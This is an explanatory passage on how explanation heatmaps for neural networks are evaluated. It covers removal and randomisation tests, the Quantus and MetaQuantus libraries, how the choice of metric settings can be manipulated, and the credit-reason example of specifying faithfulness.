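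However, only damage common to both orders cancels. If the top-ranked pixels form one compact patch and the bottom-ranked ones are scattered across the picture, one series of images may still look stranger than the other. The sign of the relevance also matters. Kakati and Puhan ranked pixels by the absolute size of their relevance, so their list ended with values near zero. A signed ranking ends with negative values, and starting with those pixels would tend to raise the score instead.

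### Telling real heatmaps from random ones

A usable removal test should at least distinguish an explanation method's output from a random selection of pixels. Cohen, Chefer and Wolf (2025), in *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods*, found that tests using the common replacements often do this poorly. To measure this separation, they altered between 10% and 50% of each image, put the scores from each test on a common scale, and calculated the average distance between the real explanation methods and the random baseline.

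| Replacement | ResNet-50 | VGG | AlexNet | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.19 |
| Mean colour | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.54 |
| Blur | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Generated fill | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.57 |

The first three networks are convolutional, and ViT is a transformer, which relates patches of the image to one another. AlexNet only had to tell cats from dogs in this test. When pixels were replaced with the mean colour, the real methods were almost indistinguishable from chance on that network. Blur did much better on the two larger convolutional networks, and on ViT it did slightly better than the team's own generated fill.

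Cohen and colleagues used the image generator Stable Diffusion for that fill. It repaints the top-ranked patches to match the name of the network's second most likely class, and the result counts as a success for the heatmap only if the network's prediction changes to that class. Random damage that changes the prediction to "jigsaw puzzle" or "fountain" therefore doesn't count.

This test is stricter, but it measures something slightly different, because painting zebra stripes onto a horse adds evidence for a zebra as well as removing evidence for a horse. Cohen and colleagues stop at 50% because beyond that the generator often adds a new object, and it could presumably do so in a smaller area too. The generator also limits the choice of pictures, since for ResNet-50 and VGG it could reliably draw only 661 of ImageNet's classes. A large distance from the random baseline doesn't prove that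 a test is right either. Cohen and colleagues use the absolute difference, so a test that placed random pixels well above every real method would also get a high value. They report that 22 participants usually preferred the heatmaps that scored higher on their test, but this is evidence only that the heatmaps are plausible.

The amount of text removed further complicates tests on language models. In one type of test, the experimenter keeps each word of the input with a probability equal to its importance score, then measures how much the model's predictions change. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, noticed that methods with higher average importance scores keep more words. On film reviews, random importance scores left about 80 words, while several gradient-based methods left only 18 to 21. The random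 scores got 0.132 for sufficiency, which measures how well the kept words preserve the prediction, compared with at most 0.089 for those gradient-based methods.

Huang and Chan correct for this by raising all of a method's scores to the same power, chosen so that every method keeps the same expected share of words. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25, 0.16 and 0.04 average 0.315. Their square roots are 0.9, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and have the same order. After the correction, the explanation methods beat random scores only when the share of words kept was above about half. Huang and Chan do not know whether this is because the model needs more context to do the task or because the methods put the most important words in the wrong order. Region perturbation avoids the problem of unequal shares by removing the same number of regions for every heatmap.

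### Randomising the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a test that damages the network instead of changing the image. A network's weights contain what it has learned, so an explanation of its behaviour should change when the weights do. For example, the derivatives of f = x₁ + 3x₂ are 1 and 3, and they change if the weights change to 2 and −1. An edge detector would draw the same outlines in a photograph whatever the weights were, yet its output could still look like a convincing explanation.

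The model randomisation test compares heatmaps computed before and after a network's learned weights are replaced with random ones. Adebayo and colleagues randomised all the weights at once, layer by layer in a cascade, and one layer at a time with the others intact. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists their measures of similarity, which include rank correlation and the structural similarity index (SSIM), a standard way to compare two pictures. It also describes a test that compares heatmaps from a normally trained network with those from one trained on shuffled labels. Guided Backpropagation was among the methods whose heatmaps appeared not to depend on the weights or the training data.

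Some researchers concluded that people should discard methods that do badly on this test, which put LRP at risk of being discarded too. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) responded in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* by arguing for a more limited use of the test. Samek was the last author, and five of the six authors had developed LRP, so they had an interest in the outcome.

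On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, Binder and colleagues found that Guided Backpropagation and LRP did badly on the randomisation test, because their heatmaps stayed relatively similar after randomisation. But when the team replaced the 30 highest-ranked regions with blurred ones, both methods clearly outperformed sensitivity maps, Integrated Gradients and a method that multiplies each derivative by its input. Binder and colleagues give two reasons why the randomisation test could be misleading.

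One concerns the measure of similarity. For matching patches A and B of two heatmaps, SSIM is

[(2μ_A μ_B + C₁) / (μ_A² + μ_B² + C₁)] · [(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂)]

where μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_AB the covariance of the two patches, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. Covariance measures whether the values in the two patches rise and fall together. If both variances are 1 and C₂ is negligible, a covariance of 0.8 makes the second factor 0.8, and a covariance of zero makes it almost zero. The test rewards low similarity. A program that ignored the network and drew fresh noise each time would therefore get a nearly perfect score. Derivatives in deep networks resemble noise, so sensitivity maps benefit from the same effect, and the score cannot show how much of the change came from the weights.

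Their other reason is that randomising the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour in place. If the intact lower layers do not respond to a patch of lake, the layers above cannot either, so a faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. When Binder and colleagues kept the lower part of VGG-16 and randomised the rest, LRP heatmaps still marked faces and the outline of a fish, but not water or grass.

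Strong signals also tend to stay strong when weights are randomised. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size, and both feed a neuron with random weights. By the formula in their theorem, the weaker group has about a 6% chance of making the larger positive contribution. The team also randomised one layer of a network with skip connections, which carry a layer's input around it unchanged. The network's scores for the 1,000 classes remained strongly correlated with the original scores, so a faithful explanation of them should also have changed little.

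These arguments explain why some similarity is legitimate, but they don't establish how much. They account well for blank areas that stay blank, and less well for similar values within the object. They also weaken as the randomisation moves down the network, because no learned pattern is left to preserve once every layer is random. Binder and colleagues concede that the removal test, which produced the contradiction, also has weaknesses, since it uses partly implausible images and different replacements give different measurements. They prefer it because it examines the trained network that people want explained, whereas the randomisation test examines a network that nobody would use.

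The outcome of the randomisation test also depends on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) designed pictures containing more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and ordinary derivatives both passed the test on these pictures. Their heatmaps highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from those of a random network.

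Binder and colleagues agree that changing a network's weights should change the explanation. They recommend using the test only to check whether it does, not to rank the methods that pass. A method can pass without explaining anything. For example, a program that used the network's weights to seed a random number generator would produce a new heatmap every time the weights changed.

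## Quantus and the evaluation of metrics

A random number generator can pass the randomisation test, but it would do no better than chance at pixel-flipping. Researchers can catch more faults by applying several tests to the same explanations. Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Quantus*, presented an open-source Python library for doing so. Anna Hedström led the work at Marina Höhne's lab, then at TU Berlin, and Samek is sixth of the eight authors. The three other libraries in their comparison offered one or two metrics each. Quantus had 27, in six categories:

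| Category | Metrics | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 9 | Whether the features marked as important affect the model's output most |
| Robustness | 4 | Whether the explanation stays stable when the input changes slightly and the output hardly changes |
| Localisation | 6 | Whether the relevance lies in a region of interest, such as the object |
| Complexity | 3 | Whether the explanation relies on few features |
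| Randomisation | 2 | Whether the explanation changes as the weights or the training labels become random |
| Axiomatic | 3 | Whether the explanation has certain formal properties |

The library has since grown to more than 35 metrics, according to PyPI's *A toolkit to evaluate neural network explanations*. As of June 2026, the latest version was 0.6.0, released in July 2025. It speeds up five faithfulness metrics by processing inputs in batches and adds initial support for Hugging Face text classifiers, according to ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*. pepy.tech's *quantus* page lists about 95,000 downloads, including automated ones.

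Users still have to choose the settings. In the 2023 paper's example of pixel-flipping, the user picks black as the replacement value and tells the program to ignore the signs of the heatmap's values. Without signs, strong evidence against the class moves to the top of the ranking, so LRP would lose an advantage it may have had in 2017. Hedström and colleagues warn that results can be highly sensitive to such choices, and they built warnings into the library. They show on ImageNet that the replacement value alone influences how four gradient-based methods rank. Version 0.3.0 changed the default way of rescaling heatmaps because the old one treated positive and negative values differently.

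### What a good score misses

Faithfulness Correlation uses the heatmap's values as well as their order. It replaces random sets of equally many pixels and correlates the fall in the network's score with the sum of the heatmap's values in each set. Suppose a model adds up three inputs that contribute 4, 2 and 1. Removing them two at a time lowers the score by 6, 5 and 3. A heatmap with the values 4, 2 and 1 has sums equal to these falls, so the correlation is 1. But the correlation is also 1 for a heatmap with the values 14, 12 and 11, whose sums are 26, 25 and 23, although this heatmap shows the three inputs as almost equally important.

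Max-Sensitivity, a robustness metric, measures the largest change in an explanation across many small perturbations of the input. A heatmap that never changes, such as a bright spot in the middle of every picture, gets the best possible score.

Photographers tend to put the object in the middle, so a heatmap that always peaks at the centre would often win the pointing game, a localisation metric. Relevance Mass Accuracy, another localisation metric, measures the share of the total relevance that falls inside the object's outline, so a uniform heatmap gets 0.6 if the object fills 60% of the picture. Both metrics also assume that the model should be using the object, but the horse classifier relied on a source tag instead.

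Samek and two colleagues at his institute, Leila Arras and Ahmed Osman, tried to make localisation a more reliable test of explanations in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, a 2022 journal article. They used CLEVR, a collection of computer-generated scenes of simple objects with questions about them. If a question asks for the colour of the only small sphere, the answer depends on that sphere, whose exact pixels are known. A good heatmap should therefore concentrate its relevance on those pixels. The team compared ten explanation methods, and some of the results contradicted earlier comparisons.

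The question determines which objects a network ought to use, but the network may reach the answer another way. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, point out that even in such artificial datasets the supposed ground truth may not reflect how the model decides. High accuracy on varied scenes makes shortcuts less likely but does not rule them out. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) distinguishes heatmaps that fill a compact region from those that trace its boundary, spread over a wide area or scatter. It finds that these patterns can affect localisation results differently depending on the metric and on how researchers represent the ground-truth region.

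Sparseness, a complexity metric, applies the Gini index, which economists use to measure income inequality, to the heatmap's values. It is 0 when all pixels have equal relevance and close to 1 when a single pixel has all of it. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025) gives the example of a remote-sensing image labelled "forest". An LRP heatmap concentrated on a small area scored 0.47 and a broad occlusion heatmap scored 0.08, although the paper considers the LRP heatmap misleading. But that judgment relies on a map of where the forest is, and the network may have needed only a small patch of it.

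The Gini index also does not depend on where the relevant pixels are, so shuffling them across the picture leaves it unchanged. *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality* (Mesgari, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a metric that does. Samek is third of the five authors. The metric uses a minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest network of links that joins a set of points. For four adjacent pixels in a row, the tree has a total length of 3, while for four pixels at the corners of a square 10 pixels wide, it has a total length of 30. The metric combines spread and cohesion in one score and favours heatmaps whose salient points lie close together in a small area.

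Mesgari and colleagues offer this as a measure of how legible a heatmap is, which is different from how faithful it is. *READ* (2026), a study of explanations for video classifiers, shows that a heatmap can be legible without being faithful. It measures contiguity, the share of selected cells with at least one selected neighbour. A control heatmap that always marks the centre gets a perfect 1.00, although it depends on neither the video nor the model.

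Random Logit, a randomisation metric, compares the heatmap for the predicted class with the heatmap for another class picked at random, and the two should differ. A method that always highlighted the same spot would fail this test, but a program that drew a different random pattern for each class name would pass without using the network.

Among the axiomatic metrics, completeness requires the heatmap's values to add up to the difference in score between the image and a reference image. Integrated Gradients has this property by design. Kavak and Wachinger (2026), in *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?*, note that completeness does not show whether the reference, or the path from the reference to the image, was a good choice. Suppose the score is x₁ · x₂ and both inputs go from 0 to 1. If they rise together, each gets an attribution of 0.5. If x₁ rises first, the product stays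 at 0 until x₂ moves, so x₁ gets 0 and x₂ gets 1. If x₂ rises first, the values are reversed. All three explanations are complete, but they divide the score differently between the inputs.

### MetaQuantus

Metrics in the same category can rank explanation methods differently. In one example from the paper on meta-evaluation, a gradient-based method ranked first of three on one faithfulness metric and last on another, with the same network and the same kind of images. Hedström and colleagues therefore built MetaQuantus, a framework for testing metrics. Samek is the fourth of the paper's six authors.

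MetaQuantus tests whether a metric is reliable, meaning that it gives consistent results. It doesn't test whether the metric is valid, meaning that it measures what it should, because that would take ground truth that nobody has. The test disturbs either the input or the network's weights. A metric's scores should hardly change if the disturbance is so small that the predicted class stays the same, but they should change if it is strong enough to change the class. For images, the paper suggests adding noise between −0.001 and 0.001 in the first case and between 0 and 1 in the second.

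Four numbers between 0 and 1 describe how well a metric does. These are the results for pixel-flipping in one of the two tests on ImageNet:

| Disturbance | Desired result | Measure | Pixel-flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | Scores stay similar | Average p-value | 0.518 |
| Strong | Scores change | 1 minus the average p-value | 0.691 |
| Small | Explanation methods keep their ranks | Share of ranks unchanged | 0.707 |
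| Strong | Explanations score worse than before | Share that do | 0.574 |

The p-values come from a statistical test that compares the scores before and after the disturbance, and a low value means that they have shifted systematically. The average of the four numbers is

(0.518 + 0.691 + 0.707 + 0.574) / 4 ≈ 0.623

Pixel-flipping got 0.774 in the other test, which gave it an overall score of 0.698. This was the highest score of the ten metrics on ImageNet, just ahead of the model randomisation test with 0.697. Faithfulness Correlation came last with 0.480.

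No metric scored 1, but even a very good metric may not be able to. If small disturbances have no systematic effect, the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average about 0.5, and most of the metrics were close to 0.5 on that component. The low score of Faithfulness Correlation is more worrying, because only 34% of the ranks stayed the same after small disturbances in one test and 33% in the other. The ImageNet experiment ranked just three explanation methods, so shuffling them at random would also have left about a third of the ranks unchanged.

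Localisation metrics reacted too little to strong disturbances. The pointing game's score got worse in only 20% of cases in one test and 3% in the other. Hedström and her coauthors suspect that the objects were too large, since even a scattered heatmap will often have its hottest point on an object that fills most of the picture. The metrics reacted more when the team used small digits pasted onto photographs. The scoring may also explain part of the weak reaction, because the pointing game records only hits and misses, and a hit that remains a hit counts as a failure to react.

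Hedström and colleagues stress that a reliable metric isn't necessarily valid. For example, a metric could ignore the heatmap and return the network's confidence in its original answer. It would do well on MetaQuantus, because small disturbances would barely affect it and strong ones would lower it sharply, but it would measure nothing about the explanation. A high score therefore can't show that a metric measures faithfulness, though a low score can count against it. Maeß, Montavon and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis*, likewise say that the practical use of each metric remains unclear partly because what it rewards is not well understood.

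### Picking the settings and training for the test

Wickstrøm, Höhne and Hedström, who also co-wrote MetaQuantus, later showed in *From Flexibility to Manipulation* (2024) how easily a researcher could exploit the freedom to choose settings. They compared LRP, sensitivity maps and KernelSHAP, which estimates each feature's contribution by switching features on and off in many combinations. They measured the area under the curve of the network's score as they replaced more and more pixels, so lower values are better. When they replaced pixels in MNIST digits with noise, LRP came last with 25.19, behind KernelSHAP with 23.94 and sensitivity maps with 20.23. When they used blur instead, LRP came first with 19.31, while KernelSHAP scored 24.87 and sensitivity maps 22.96.

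They then searched for the settings that gave a chosen method the largest advantage over its rivals. They considered 18 combinations, all based on common practice, by varying the size of the removed regions (three options), what replaced them (three options), and whether the heatmaps were rescaled. On a collection of chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. On ImageNet, however, sensitivity maps stayed ahead whichever method they tried to favour, though the gap sometimes almost vanished.

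Wickstrøm and colleagues propose ranking the methods under every combination and averaging the ranks. Over all four image collections, LRP had an average rank of 0.29, KernelSHAP 0.31 and sensitivity maps 0.41, where 0 is best. The first two are practically tied, given how much the ranks varied between settings. Averaging makes it harder to pick one favourable setting, but someone still has to decide which settings to include, and Wickstrøm and colleagues warn that a bad selection could make manipulation easier. Averaging also treats every setting as equally appropriate. On ImageNet, sensitivity maps had the best score in the standard setting and in all three settings the search found, yet the worst average rank.

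Researchers can also train an explanation method on the metric, as Schinagl and colleagues did. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, train a second network to produce heatmaps that score well on the insertion and deletion tests. Averaged over four image classifiers, their method had the highest faithfulness of the nine they compared, 0.494, although it came fifth on VGG16. They trained it on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others.

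If the metric captures what people want from an explanation, training for it makes sense. But the method may learn to exploit the metric's flaws, and testing it on new images with the same metric won't reveal this. To guard against it, Møller and colleagues vary the replacement value and the number of pixels during training. However, both replacements in their main test, black and blur, were among the three they used in training. They also report good results on other metrics, including how much of the image must be removed before the predicted class changes. For ResNet-50, this was 17% with their method and 24% with RISE, which covers random parts of the image. This is also a removal test, though, and probably shares many of the same weaknesses.

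Optimizing an explanation method for the metric used to evaluate it does not always improve its score much. Kavak and Wachinger's method steers its explanations with a reward based on that metric, but it kept 96–99% of its best score when the steering was switched off. Most of its success apparently came from averaging over many paths between the reference and the image.

### The claim behind a heatmap

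Grant Shanklin, Jiří Němeček and Asia Biega argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that many metrics disagree because they test different claims. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a heatmap doesn't specify which claim about the model it is meant to make. Suppose a picture shows two horses, either of which is enough for the label "horse", and a heatmap marks one of them. If the experimenter keeps only the marked pixels, the label stays the same and the heatmap looks good. But if the experimenter removes those pixels, the label also stays the same, which makes the heatmap look bad. Together, the tests correctly show that the marked horse is sufficient for the label but not necessary.

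Shanklin and colleagues call faithfulness "incompletely specified". An evaluator has to decide which altered inputs to compare with the original, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They describe eight existing metrics, including the AOPC, in terms of these choices, and argue that the evaluator has to justify them by the purpose of the explanation. On this view, averaging ranks over many settings may mix answers to different questions.

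Their case study concerns lenders in the United States, who must state the "principal reasons" when they turn down an applicant for credit. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure that compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, divides the difference in score among factors such as credit history, and names the factors with the largest shares. One purpose of the law is to show applicants where they fell short, which favours comparing them with people who only just qualified. The bank's researchers allow for this comparison, but their illustration uses a much stronger profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

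The purpose does not determine how to treat factors that act together. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 to the risk score, but only in combination, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, so the first two factors get 2 each, and a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. If the record of credit use was wrong, the applicant would have no reason to check it, because the notice doesn't mention it. Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone isn't a general solution. When two factors are present and either is enough for a penalty, changing only one has no effect, so both are ranked as if they didn't matter.

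Asking for a justification could also make manipulation harder, provided researchers commit to a purpose before they see the scores. They would still have some freedom, as the credit example shows.

In 2025, Samek described heatmaps as showing which parts of an input contributed and how much. Pixel-flipping tests only how the parts are ranked by contribution. Testing the amounts requires a metric such as infidelity, which uses the heatmap's values to predict how far the score will fall and penalises the squared error. If the predicted fall is 0.3 and the actual fall is 0.1, the penalty is (0.3 − 0.1)² = 0.04.

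The Quantus paper also recommends that evaluators consider who will use the explanation, and the MetaQuantus paper notes that a faithful explanation may be too complex for its intended users. A developer looking for a source tag in the corner of horse pictures might accept a messy but faithful heatmap, while a layperson may get little from it. Samek's 2026 work on compactness addresses legibility with a separate metric.
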